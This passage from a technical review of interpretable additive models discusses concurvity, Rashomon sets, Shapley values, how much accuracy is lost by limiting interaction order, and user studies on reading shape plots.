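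Checking the covariates for correlation may not reveal the problem. In another example, $x_1$ follows a normal distribution around zero, $x_2$ is its absolute value, and the outcome equals $x_2$. The two covariates have zero correlation, because $x_2$ is large at both ends of $x_1$'s range. But a V-shaped curve for $x_1$ predicts the outcome as well as a straight line for $x_2$. A neural additive model used both curves, and their outputs had a correlation of 0.92.

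Zhang and colleagues show how concurvity can mislead someone who wants to know which covariates matter. They simulated seven covariates and the outcome

$$y = 2x_1^2 + x_5^3 + 2\sin(x_6) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. In the simulation, $x_5$ is the square of $x_3$ plus a little noise of its own, so $x_3^6$ is a good substitute for $x_5^3$. They trained neural additive models on different sets of covariates:

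| Covariates | Test error |
|---|---|
| All | 0.521 |
| $x_1$, $x_5$, $x_6$ | 0.528 |
| $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_6$ | 0.539 |

The error of each model varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so the two small models are hard to tell apart by error. Both consist of three curves and are easy to read. But a scientist who saw only the model with $x_3$ would not learn that $x_5$ matters, and might conclude that $x_3$ affects the outcome directly, when it acts only through other covariates.

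Siems and colleagues propose to discourage concurvity during training. They add a multiple $\lambda$ of the following penalty to the prediction error:

$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i),\, f_j(x_j)\big)\right|.$$

One measure of how strongly a model's curves are related is the average absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair. If all the correlations are zero, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances. The curves then cannot cancel one another out, because the sum can have zero variance only if every curve is flat.

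They tested the penalty on Californian house prices, training 60 models with it and 60 without. The curves for the number of households and the population largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, but were nearly flat with it. The penalty also made the importance of each covariate vary less from one model to the next. However, it raised the average test error from 0.58 to 0.64, about 10 per cent. That is a substantial increase, given that Zhang and colleagues' two small models differ by only 2 per cent.

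The penalty also tends to make a model rely on only one of two correlated covariates, and which one can be arbitrary. When Siems and colleagues gave a model two identical covariates, it relied on one or the other depending on its random starting weights. When the correlation was 0.9, it usually relied on the one that determined the outcome. In the Californian models, the penalty pushed the model towards relying on either latitude or longitude. This makes the graphs tidier, but house prices depend on both coordinates, so a reader would learn less about the market from a model that suppresses one.

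Zhang and colleagues also object that uncorrelated outputs can still depend on each other, as happened when they applied this penalty to the function $\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$ discussed earlier. Correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line. In Siems and colleagues' own example with the absolute value, the penalty reduced the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03, but one curve's output was then roughly the absolute value of the other's. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising nonlinear dependence too. That would address this problem, but it would not tell an analyst which of two interchangeable covariates belongs in the model.

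### Fitting methods that disagree

Different models can also fit the same data well without making the same predictions. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Chang, Tan and colleagues studied it in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021) by fitting additive models of order 1 to ten datasets with a range of algorithms. Four of the algorithms had almost the same average accuracy, ranking a random positive case above a random negative one 86.4 to 86.6 per cent of the time.

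Their curves could still differ a great deal. Chang and colleagues compared three methods on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, with six covariates including race and length of stay in custody. The methods were smoothing splines, boosted trees that pick the most useful covariate at each step, and a third method that favours flat curves with few jumps. All three ranked the defendants about equally well. The trees showed almost no effect of race, while the other two methods showed a clear one. For length of stay, the splines showed a steep rise in risk, while the method that favours flat curves showed no effect.

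The trees did show an effect of race when the program went through the covariates in turn instead of always choosing the most useful one. The flat race curve therefore resulted from the fitting order, and correlated covariates may have absorbed the effect. An auditor who looked at the sparser model could wrongly conclude that race plays no part, which counts against the idea that fewer terms make a model easier to understand.

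Sparser models also sometimes predicted worse for small groups. On census data about income, the sparser trees' loss was 5 per cent higher overall but 19 per cent higher for the 271 people in the "other" racial category. In the data on defendants, the loss rose by 6 per cent for the 31 Asian defendants and fell by 2 per cent for the 11 Native American ones, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

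Chang and colleagues believe some methods still deserve more trust than others. They kept the covariates of six real datasets but replaced the outcomes with the predictions of a known additive model, to compare each method's curves with the true ones. Each method did best on outcomes from a model of its own kind, so they scored the methods by their worst result over five kinds of model, from 0 for the least faithful method to 100 for the most faithful. The method that favours flat curves averaged 54, one version of boosted trees 52, explainable boosting machines 38 and splines 35.

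Chang and colleagues recommend trees based on all their criteria taken together, partly because trees detect sudden changes. In intensive care data, the trees' curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But when they generated outcomes from a smooth curve, the trees' curve still dropped at 175 and jumped at 225. A sudden change in such a curve is therefore a reason to examine the data, but does not by itself show that treatment changes at that point. Their overall ranking also favors models that use many covariates, which someone looking for a short model might dispute.

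### Sets of near-optimal models

Instead of trusting one method, an analyst can study all the models that fit almost as well as the best one. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, do this for additive models whose curves are step functions. Let $\omega$ be the list of all the heights of the steps, together with the constant. The loss $\mathcal{L}(\omega)$ combines the prediction error with penalties on large heights and on the number of steps. The set of good models, or Rashomon set, is

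$$R(\theta) = \{\omega : \mathcal{L}(\omega) \le \theta\}.$$

In most of their examples, $\theta$ is 1 per cent above the lowest possible loss.

With the positions of the steps fixed, the loss has a single minimum and rises around it like the sides of a bowl. The models below a given level therefore fill a region that is roughly an ellipsoid. Zhong and colleagues search for the largest ellipsoid that lies almost entirely inside the set:

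$$(\omega - \omega_c)^\top Q\,(\omega - \omega_c) \le 1,$$

where $\omega_c$ is its centre and the matrix $Q$ determines its shape. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the heights can change a great deal without much loss of accuracy. Concurvity produces such directions, because one curve can rise while others fall to compensate. From one ellipsoid, the program can derive those for models with fewer steps in less than a thousandth of a second each.

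With the ellipsoid, one can separate conclusions that hold for all good models from those that depend on the choice of model. Zhong and colleagues measure a covariate's importance by the average absolute height of its curve, and calculate its lowest and highest importance across the good models. In a model of diabetes, blood glucose was important even where its importance was lowest, and its curve had nearly the same rising shape at both the lowest and highest importance. A physician can therefore rely on this result more than on a curve from a single fitted model.

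Other features are fragile. The intensive-care curve for how well oxygen passes into the blood drops suddenly near 330. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid and found a drop at that position in 7,012 of them, while some of the others had a jump upwards. The step covers only about one patient in 8,000, so its height hardly affects the loss. A dramatic feature of a graph can therefore depend on very few patients. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the dip in their own curve to patients whose missing measurements had been replaced with the average of 332. The step covers far too few patients to contain all of these, so the result does not refute their explanation.

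Users can also ask for a curve with a particular shape. The diabetes model's blood pressure curve had a jump near 60, and Zhong and colleagues asked for a version without it. No model in the ellipsoid had exactly that curve, so the program found the closest one, which kept a small jump. The search took about two thousandths of a second. Unlike choosing a model from the ellipsoid, setting a curve to zero or redrawing it by hand does not ensure that the edited model still fits the data.

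Some researchers see the abundance of good models as an advantage. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes this abundance to noise in the data and argues that a large set of good models is likely to include simple ones. For example, if a complicated curve and all the curves near it fit well, some of those nearby curves will be smoother. This is a good reason to expect that a short, accurate sum exists, but it does not help to decide which of several short sums describes the world correctly, and noise makes that decision harder.

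Models in the set can also give different predictions for the same person. *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which collects near-optimal models of several types, adapts a measure of how much their predictions for the same case vary. Two additive models with the same overall accuracy may place the same patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that experts should receive several models instead of one, though a single model may be enough for automating decisions, because the model then mainly needs to behave predictably. The advice is sound for someone who wants to learn about the data, but ten models with ten curves each would give that person a hundred curves to read. A band around each curve would take less space, but it would hide which curves belong together. For instance, if the curve for households rises in one model, the curve for population may have to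 fall in the same model to compensate. Zhong and colleagues say they do not know how people could take in so many models, and suggest an interactive display.

### Shapley values as additive models

Analysts often explain a black-box model after training instead of fitting an additive one, but this does not avoid the problem. The most common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. To explain a prediction, the analyst reveals the patient's covariates one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A covariate's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

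Bordt and von Luxburg show that these values are shares of the terms in an additive model:

$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

Shapley values split each interaction term equally among its covariates. If the covariates are independent, the terms are those of the functional ANOVA decomposition, so Shapley values also depend on the distribution of the covariates. For example, if recovery requires both drugs and a proportion $p$ of patients takes each one independently, the average prediction is $p^2$. The prediction for a patient who takes both is 1, and each drug receives half the difference. That is 0.375 if half of all patients take each drug, but only 0.095 if 90 per cent do.

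A single Shapley value also cannot show whether a covariate acts alone or through interactions. It can even be zero for a covariate that appears in several interaction terms, if their contributions cancel out. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore define *n*-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to $n$ covariates. If the model is additive with order $n$ or lower, these numbers are exactly the values of its terms. For $n = 1$, plotting a covariate's Shapley values for many patients traces its curve. If the model contains interactions, patients of the same age have different Shapley values for age, so the points scatter around a curve.

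This result requires either independent covariates or averaging in which the analyst draws the unrevealed covariates independently of the revealed ones. Estimation adds further errors. Bordt and von Luxburg tested a checkerboard function that consists of a single interaction, and with too few samples their estimates showed false lower-order effects. With three covariates, these effects disappeared given enough samples, but with seven, a practical number of samples was enough only to detect the interaction, not to estimate it precisely.

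Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, extend the link to correlated covariates, for which the average does take the revealed values into account. This can create an interaction term where the model has none. Take the function $x_1 + x_2$, where both covariates have mean 0 and variance 1, follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. Someone who knows only $x_1$ expects $x_2$ to be $0.9x_1$, so the single term for $x_1$ is $1.9x_1$. The decomposition is then

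$$x_1 + x_2 = 1.9x_1 + 1.9x_2 - 0.9(x_1 + x_2).$$

The last term removes information that the two single terms count twice. Enouen and Liu call such an interaction redundant, and call an interaction synergistic when the covariates have a genuine joint effect. Shapley values cannot distinguish the two kinds. Under Ferrere and colleagues' condition, $x_1 + x_2$ would remain two straight lines with no interaction. When covariates are correlated, an analyst therefore has to state the decomposition rule as well as the distribution.

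Enouen and Liu also train additive models that produce Shapley values directly. During training, they hide random sets of covariates and include a term in the sum only if all its covariates are visible. Training the model to predict well from the visible covariates forces each term into its purified form. Dividing each term's value among its covariates then gives the Shapley values.

They draw a practical test from this connection. If an additive model of order 1 can match a black-box model's accuracy, or reproduce its predictions, Shapley values are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it cannot, the values probably blur important interactions. On photographs of birds, a neural network identified the species correctly 65 per cent of the time, while a sum of separate functions of small image patches did so only 33 per cent of the time. Shapley values for the network's predictions therefore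 omit much of what the network does. Matching accuracy is weak evidence that Shapley values are trustworthy, because Chang and colleagues found equally accurate models with very different curves, so reproducing the predictions is a better test.

*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) fits curves directly to a neural network's predictions. On loan data, these curves reproduced the network's scores with a typical error of 1.7, compared with 4.8 for curves derived from Shapley values. On the pneumonia data, the errors were 0.35 and 0.46. Where the network contains an interaction, the fitted curves include only its best additive approximation. If the network had learned that recovery requires both drugs, each drug's curve would still rise by the proportion of patients who take the other one.

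## How much accuracy is lost by limiting the order

A model made of single curves cannot represent an interaction, but this hardly affects its predictions if the interactions in the data are weak. The first three views on the limit therefore depend partly on how much accuracy each further order adds, which researchers can measure. On most tabular datasets, pairs recover much of the accuracy that single curves lose, and larger interactions add less. There are clear exceptions, and the size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

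### What a fair comparison requires

To isolate the effect of order, a researcher has to train the models on the same data, test them on the same held-out cases, tune them with equal care and build their terms in the same way. The researcher also needs an unrestricted model, such as a random forest or an ordinary neural network, to estimate how low the error can go. If $E_k$ is the test error at order $k$ and $E_{\text{full}}$ is the error of the unrestricted model, then order $k$ recovers the following share of the accuracy that single curves lose:

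$$\frac{E_1 - E_k}{E_1 - E_{\text{full}}}.$$

The share of the loss that pairs recover depends on which unrestricted model is used for comparison. For Californian house prices, Enouen and Liu report that SIAN, their sparse additive network, had an error of 0.378 with single curves and 0.302 with pairs. The pairs recovered 80 per cent of the loss relative to an ordinary network, which had an error of 0.283, but 51 per cent relative to boosted trees, which had an error of 0.229. The boosted trees are the better standard because they achieved the lower error.

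An unrestricted model can also do worse than a restricted one, since higher-order terms need more data and can fit noise. These experiments therefore measure how a limit on order affects accuracy with the data available. They cannot rule out interactions that a model could learn only from a larger sample.

### From straight lines to curves, and from curves to pairs

*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) compared single-curve models with random forests on eleven real datasets. It used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. Errors were scaled so that spline curves had an error of 1. The average error was then 1.45 for straight lines, 0.95 for curves built from small trees and 0.84 for random forests. The tree-based curves therefore closed about four-fifths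 of the gap between straight lines and random forests.

The average hides large differences between datasets. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each model misclassified in four of them.

| Dataset | Straight lines | Curves from small trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (A–M or N–Z) | 27.5 | 17.2 | 6.2 |
| Magic | 21.0 | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| Spam e-mail | 7.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
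| Adult (income above $50,000) | 16.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 |

On the income data, single curves lost no accuracy, but on the letters data they made almost three times as many errors as the random forest. The letters from A to M have no shape in common, so a model has to recognise each one by a combination of measurements. The letters data account for most of the average gap in classification. Excluding this dataset reduces the difference between the normalised errors of the tree-based curves and the random forest from 0.14 to 0.04.

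Comparing the curves only with a random forest can understate how much accuracy they lose by leaving out interactions. On data about the strength of concrete, the curves had an error of 4.89, slightly lower than the random forest's 4.98 but 15 per cent higher than the 4.25 reached by Additive Groves, another unrestricted method.

In 2013, Lou and colleagues described additive models with one curve per covariate as significantly less accurate than models that permit interactions. They proposed adding functions of pairs of covariates, which closed most of that gap on many of their datasets.

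### Orders up to five

SIAN provides a more direct test of how order affects accuracy, because Enouen and Liu used the same selection procedure and the same kind of subnetwork at every order. The first five rows of the table give mean squared error, so lower is better. The last two give the percentage of the time that the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better.

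| Dataset | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Ordinary network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances' energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 | 1.188 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 | 0.157 |
| Californian house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.229 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.465 |
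| Year of a song | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.881 |
| Higgs boson | 77.1 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 82.3 | 74.0 |
| Deaths in hospital | 84.8 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 84.3 |

Pairs improved the predictions on six of the seven datasets. On five of those six, moving from curves to pairs helped more than moving from pairs to order 5, and on the song data the two gains were about equal. On the seventh, the appliance data, pairs and triples each raised the error, and the unrestricted models did worst. Enouen and Liu suggest that many of the patterns in that dataset involve only one covariate.

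For bicycle rentals, adding pairs cut the error by two-thirds, and adding triples made no clear difference. The ordinary network did hardly better than single curves on these data, although boosted trees had less than half its error. Treating that network's accuracy as the best achievable would therefore suggest that single curves lose almost no accuracy. The network in Enouen and Liu's *INSTASHAP* did much better on bicycle data, leaving 6.6 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.4 per cent for single curves and 6.2 per cent for a low-order additive model with interactions.

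The ordinary network beat SIAN on only two datasets, the songs and the Higgs boson. Enouen and Liu infer that these contain important interactions of more than five covariates. But they also tested NODE-GA²M, an additive model of order 2 that builds its terms from decision trees trained like neural networks. It beat SIAN's order-5 model on both, with an error of 0.806 on the songs and a ranking score of 81.1 per cent on the Higgs data. Much of SIAN's shortfall therefore came from how it selected or fitted its terms, which weakens their inference.

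The same method provides the best evidence for triples. When Enouen and Liu extended NODE-GA²M to triples, its error on Californian house prices fell by a fifth, from 0.222 to 0.175, well below that of any unrestricted model they tried. The extended model also used their selection procedure, so the triples may not account for the entire gain. On the wine data, the extension lowered the error from 0.521 to 0.496, but SIAN reached 0.497 with pairs.

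### A few pairs or all of them

A model with every pair of covariates has far more graphs to read than one with a few pairs, so it matters whether the extra pairs improve the predictions. Refaeli and colleagues trained neural additive models of order 2 on nine datasets, once with all pairs and once with a restricted set. The restriction limits the size of each group of covariates that the terms link, directly or through a chain of shared covariates. For the bicycle data, which have 12 covariates, a limit of four per group allows at most 18 of the 66 possible pairs.

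| Dataset | Test cases | Correct with all pairs (%) | Correct with few pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9,769 | 86.35 | 86.47 |
| Californian house prices | 4,128 | 88.86 | 87.77 |
| Bicycle rentals | 3,476 | 92.32 | 91.63 |
| HELOC (credit) | 2,000 | 72.45 | 74.05 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 1,056 | 67.42 | 67.99 |

On the other four datasets, the two models had the same accuracy. These ties are weak evidence because the test sets contained only 61 to 200 cases. For heart disease, single curves tied with both models at 52 correct out of 61, and an ordinary network classified one more patient correctly.

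Leaving out most of the pairs changed the accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, and on three datasets the smaller model did better. But a small change in accuracy can be a large part of what the pairs contribute. On the Californian data, the model with only single curves classified 86.19 per cent correctly. Adding all the pairs raised this by 2.7 points, while adding the restricted set raised it by 1.6, about 60 per cent as much.

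Refaeli and colleagues also raised the order of the restricted bicycle model. Its accuracy was 91.63 per cent at order 2, 91.80 at order 3 and 92.95 at order 4. Of the 3,476 test hours, the order-3 model classified six more correctly than the order-2 model, and the order-4 model classified 40 more than the order-3 model. All these results come from a single split of the data, and a new split could easily reverse the small gain at order 3.

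The gain at order 4 is larger, but its cause is unclear. Refaeli and colleagues raised the limit on group size along with the order, from four covariates to five and then six, so the larger models could also contain more pairs. The order-2 model with all pairs was more accurate than the restricted order-3 model, so for these data, including the missing pairs helped more than adding triples to a restricted set.

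### Five additive methods against six standard ones

*GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) independently compared additive and standard methods on twelve datasets, because people who invent a method may tune it more carefully than its competitors. The additive methods were splines, neural additive models, explainable boosting machines with ten pairs of interacting covariates, GAMI-Net and ExNN, a neural version of projection pursuit. The standard methods were linear or logistic regression, a decision tree, random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and an ordinary neural network.

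One of the four black-box methods had the best result or tied for it on eight datasets, and an additive method did so on five. Zschech and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and they call the differences between the best models of each kind marginal. The largest difference was 0.019, in the typical error for bicycle rentals. That is large in relative terms, because the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, had an error of 0.060, almost 50% higher than the 0.041 of the best boosted trees.

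The study is less useful for comparing orders because Zschech and colleagues mostly used default settings. The table gives the typical errors on three of their datasets.

| Dataset | Linear regression | Splines (order 1) | Neural additive model (order 1) | Explainable boosting machine (order 2) | Best boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.499 | 0.182 | 1.214 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
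| Californian house prices | 0.352 | 0.242 | 1.131 | 0.181 | 0.163 |
| Violent crimes | 0.312 | 0.503 | 1.152 | 0.311 | 0.320 |

On the first two datasets, the explainable boosting machine appears to recover 87 and 77 per cent of what the splines lose. But for crimes, the splines did much worse than straight lines, which are also of order 1, so their order cannot explain the error. Order cannot explain the neural additive model's errors either, because its curves can also be straight lines. Zschech and colleagues attribute those errors to severe overfitting under the default settings. Because models of the same order differ so much, the gap between the splines and the boosting machine cannot be due to pairs alone.

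ExNN had the best result of any additive method on the airline and bank data, but this is not evidence that low order is enough, because each of its curves can depend on a mix of all the covariates. Zschech and colleagues found its plots hardly interpretable when many covariates were involved.

### Hundreds of covariates, and images

With hundreds or thousands of covariates, the number of terms can matter more than their order. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* reports the accuracy of several models on six datasets with that many covariates, averaged over ten training runs. The additive models in the table are neural additive models with selected terms.

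| Dataset | 50 curves | 500 curves | 50 curves and 50 pairs | 500 curves and 500 pairs | Ordinary network | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone sensors | 97.6 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| Spoken letters | 92.6 | 95.8 | 94.7 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Pictures of clothing | 82.0 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 84.7 |
| Epsilon | 84.4 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
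| Guillermo | 75.5 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 97.9 |

On the Epsilon data, going from 50 to 500 curves raised the accuracy by almost five points, while adding 500 pairs to the 500 curves made practically no difference. Logistic regression, which has neither interactions nor curves, was the most accurate model on these data and on the handwritten digits. Limiting the order of the terms would therefore lose no accuracy here, though limiting their number would.

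On the pictures of clothing, by contrast, a model with 50 curves and 50 pairs matched one with 500 curves, so allowing pairs cut the number of terms to a fifth. With 500 of each, the additive model came within 1.5 points of the ordinary network. But that network treats the pixels as a plain list, and one designed for images would be a stronger benchmark.

Enouen and Liu modified such a network for their *INSTASHAP* experiment with bird photographs so that each term depended on a single patch of the image, a two-by-two block of patches, or a three-by-three block.

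| Model | Correct species, of 200 (%) | Correct family, of 37 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single patches | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| Blocks of 2 × 2 patches | 45.8 | 66.3 |
| Blocks of 3 × 3 patches | 46.8 | 66.8 |
| Unrestricted network | 65.0 | 81.8 |

Increasing the patches per term from one to four raised species accuracy by 12.6 points, but going from four to nine added only one more point. Even terms of nine patches recovered well under half of the lost accuracy. Enouen and Liu conclude that the unrestricted network uses interactions between distant patches, or among more patches at once, although they say a better additive design might narrow the gap. Each patch contains many pixels, so even the terms in the first row are far too complicated to draw as curves.

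Enouen and Liu expect a similar gap for text but did not test it. The gap seems likely because the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a phrase several words later, and a model that adds up a separate contribution from each word cannot represent that reversal.

### Do tabular benchmarks favour low order?

The good results for low-order models come mostly from tabular data, which may favour them. A column usually records a quantity that means something by itself, such as age or temperature, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing. Sample size also matters, because small samples make large interactions hard to learn even if they exist. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the datasets are small, but lose accuracy when high-order interactions dominate.

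The studies also share many of their datasets. Bicycle rentals appear in four of the comparisons above and Californian house prices in three, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had all used different data. The bicycle data are also unusually favourable to pairs, because one pair, the hour and the working day, accounts for so much of the variance. In contrast, triples helped considerably on Radenovic and colleagues' forest data.

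Rudin and colleagues answer the claim that accuracy requires a black box by arguing that interpretable models generally lose no accuracy, even on fixed benchmarks, and that they can solve the hardest image benchmarks as well. This does not show that low order is enough, because they let the meaning of "interpretable" vary by domain, and an interpretable image model need not be a sum of terms that each use only a few covariates. The results for birds are compatible with their position but still count against low-order models of images.

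They also object that most benchmarks use datasets that nobody cleans or updates after seeing a model's results. In practice, an analyst who can read a model may find and correct errors in the data, as Caruana and colleagues could with the heart rates recorded as zero. Benchmark scores don't reflect these corrections, so they can understate the value of a readable model.

But static datasets can also understate the accuracy lost by limiting the order, because the test cases usually come from the same population as the training cases. In the earlier example of two drugs that work only together, the best model of order 1 explains 95 per cent of the variance at a hospital where 90 per cent of patients take each drug, so the interaction would seem hardly to matter on a benchmark from that hospital. Used without refitting at a hospital where half the patients take each drug, the same model explains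 only 10 per cent of the variance. A model with the interaction term would be exactly right at both hospitals.

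## How many graphs and how many interacting covariates people can read

An interaction term can make a model more accurate, but it helps people understand the model only if they can read the term. In separate experiments, psychologists have measured how many interacting covariates people can follow, and computer scientists have measured how many graphs people can take in. Some readers want to predict what a model will do, while others want to find its errors or edit it. Most of the experiments concern prediction.

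### Interactions of up to five covariates

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford et al., 2005) reports the best-known experiment on interaction order. The participants were 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all of whom had experience with this kind of data. For each problem, they saw a bar graph and an incomplete description of an interaction, and completed the description by choosing the wording that matched the bars. The data were invented and concerned everyday topics such as cakes, and every covariate had only two values.

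Such an interaction is a difference between differences. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cakes 1 point higher than frozen ones, and fresh carrot cakes 3 points higher than frozen ones. The preference for fresh cakes grows by 2 points from chocolate to carrot, so freshness and flavour interact. If this preference grows by 3 points among iced cakes but by only 1 among plain ones, there is a three-way interaction of 2 points between freshness, flavour and icing. In a four-way interaction, those 2 points change with a fourth covariate. Calculating the four-way interaction requires all 16 bars, with eight added and eight subtracted.

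Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. With five covariates, the participants did no better than chance. Extra bars or longer descriptions probably didn't cause the drop from three-way to four-way interactions, because Halford and colleagues compared a four-way interaction with two separate three-way ones, keeping the number of bars and the amount of text as equal as possible. The participants apparently struggled because they had to consider all four covariates together.

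The University of Queensland announced in *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that most people cannot represent relations between more than four variables. This limit may be too high for fitted models, because their covariates often have far more than two values. It can also be too low, because some high-order interactions do not require the reader to work through a chain of differences. If patients recover only when they meet four conditions, the graph has one tall bar among 16, and most people could describe it at a glance. Wood and colleagues' yearly maps of air pollution are also easier to read than one would expect from their order.

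Splitting a function into separate terms does not remove the difficulty either. With binary covariates and groups of equal size, a purified three-way term contains only one number, which is positive in four cells and negative in the other four. For the cakes, that number is a quarter of a point. To explain what it means, a reader still has to work through differences between differences.

People can misread even a two-way interaction if the graph does not suit it. Ali, of the University of Huddersfield, recorded what people said while interpreting six bar or line graphs, each relating three variables (two covariates and an outcome). Many of those who saw line graphs misread them or could not interpret them, while those who saw bar graphs did not make these errors. Ali attributes the difference to the lines, which are so prominent that they distract people from the rest of the graph. Replacing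 a heat map with several curves, one for each value of the second covariate, may therefore make the interaction harder to read.

### Memorising up to 12 covariates

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence on the number of graphs. They argue that the number of covariates is too crude a measure of difficulty, because a straight line is easier to read than a curve with many bends. They count visual chunks instead. Turning points divide a curve into chunks, so a curve has one more chunk than it has turning points.

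Suppose a model of hospital deaths has three curves. Risk rises steadily with age, which counts as one chunk. It is lowest at a normal temperature and rises on both sides, which adds two. The blood pressure curve falls, rises and falls again, which adds three. The display has six chunks but only three covariates. Straight lines and the bars that can replace them each have their own weight in the count.

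Abdul and colleagues showed 305 people displays of a model of Boston house prices with 4, 8 or 12 covariates. Some displays showed every covariate as a curve, while others showed some or all of them as straight lines or as bars for their weights. Each person studied one display for as long as they wanted, knowing that they would later have to answer questions without it. Reading time rose with the number of graphs. Each curve added about twice as much to the logarithm of reading time as a straight-line graph did, and nearly three times as much as a bar. If the logarithms are natural, each extra curve lengthened the reading time by about 15 per cent, so 12 curves would take about three times as long to study as four.

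But the experiment does not show that chunks are the right unit. Displays with more curves also had more chunks, at a nearly constant rate of about 3.4 per curve, so Abdul and colleagues could hardly separate the two. In the one analysis that included both, displays with more chunks had slightly shorter reading times at a fixed number of curves. All the predictors together, including age and memory for the display, explained only 34 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of reading time.

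Abdul and colleagues' second experiment compared three models of the same data, each with up to 12 covariates. One was a full additive model, shown as a grid of curves, and another was a linear model, shown as a bar chart of weights. The third was a simplified additive model, which drops weak covariates, replaces nearly straight curves with bars and smooths the rest. They picked a simplified model that was about as accurate as the full one and should take about as long to read as the linear one. They report 398 participants, but the three groups they list add up to 381.

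| Task | Linear model | Simplified model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the display | faster | faster | slower |
| Drawing the effects from memory | better | better | worse |
| Matching covariates to their graphs from memory | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Calculating the effect of a change, with the display in view | least accurate | in between | most accurate |

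For the drawing task, a program turned each person's sketches into a model and compared that model's predictions with those of the model on display. For the last task, participants answered questions such as how much the price would change if a covariate went from one value to another. A reader can answer from a curve by subtracting one height from another, and the other curves on the page barely interfere, but using a weight requires multiplication. Participants complained about the arithmetic and found negative weights confusing.

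A full set of curves was therefore the hardest display to remember but the best one to consult. This fits the distinction between Lipton's simulatability, which requires only that a person can work through a prediction, and Räz's functional interpretability, which requires a grasp of the whole function. People who must remember the model need a stricter limit on the number of curves than people who can look at it on a screen.

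These results come from unusually capable readers. Fewer than a quarter of the people who attempted either experiment passed the screening, which included a test of reading graphs. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most people are not qualified enough to interpret such displays. They also left out interactions. They note that heat maps would need a different measure because readers have to judge areas and small differences in colour.

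### Smooth curves and jagged ones

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studied the shape of a curve separately from the number of curves. They fitted three kinds of additive model to 20 real datasets and selected 144 curves, from which they removed all labels. Then they asked 57 people, all of whom had a perfect score on a short test of reading line graphs, to rate the mental effort each curve required on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating depended mainly on the number of kinks, by which they mean local peaks and troughs:

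$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377\,\ln(1 + \text{kinks}).$$

This formula explains 86.4 per cent of the variance in the average ratings. The first few kinks add the most. Going from one to two adds 0.56 points, while going from 11 to 12 adds 0.11.

Kruschel and colleagues consider kinks a better measure than visual chunks, which explained 85.7 per cent. But under Abdul and colleagues' definition, a curve always has exactly one more chunk than it has kinks, so the two counts contain the same information. The small difference must come from how the programs detect a change of direction. The result is better read as support for counting turning points on a logarithmic scale than as evidence that one measure is better than the other.

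Individual judgements were less predictable than the averages. When participants had to say which of two curves took more effort, the formula's prediction matched their answer 75 per cent of the time, was the opposite 16 per cent of the time, and was a tie in the remaining cases. Effort is also different from understanding, although in a preliminary analysis more people misread values from the curves with higher predicted effort.

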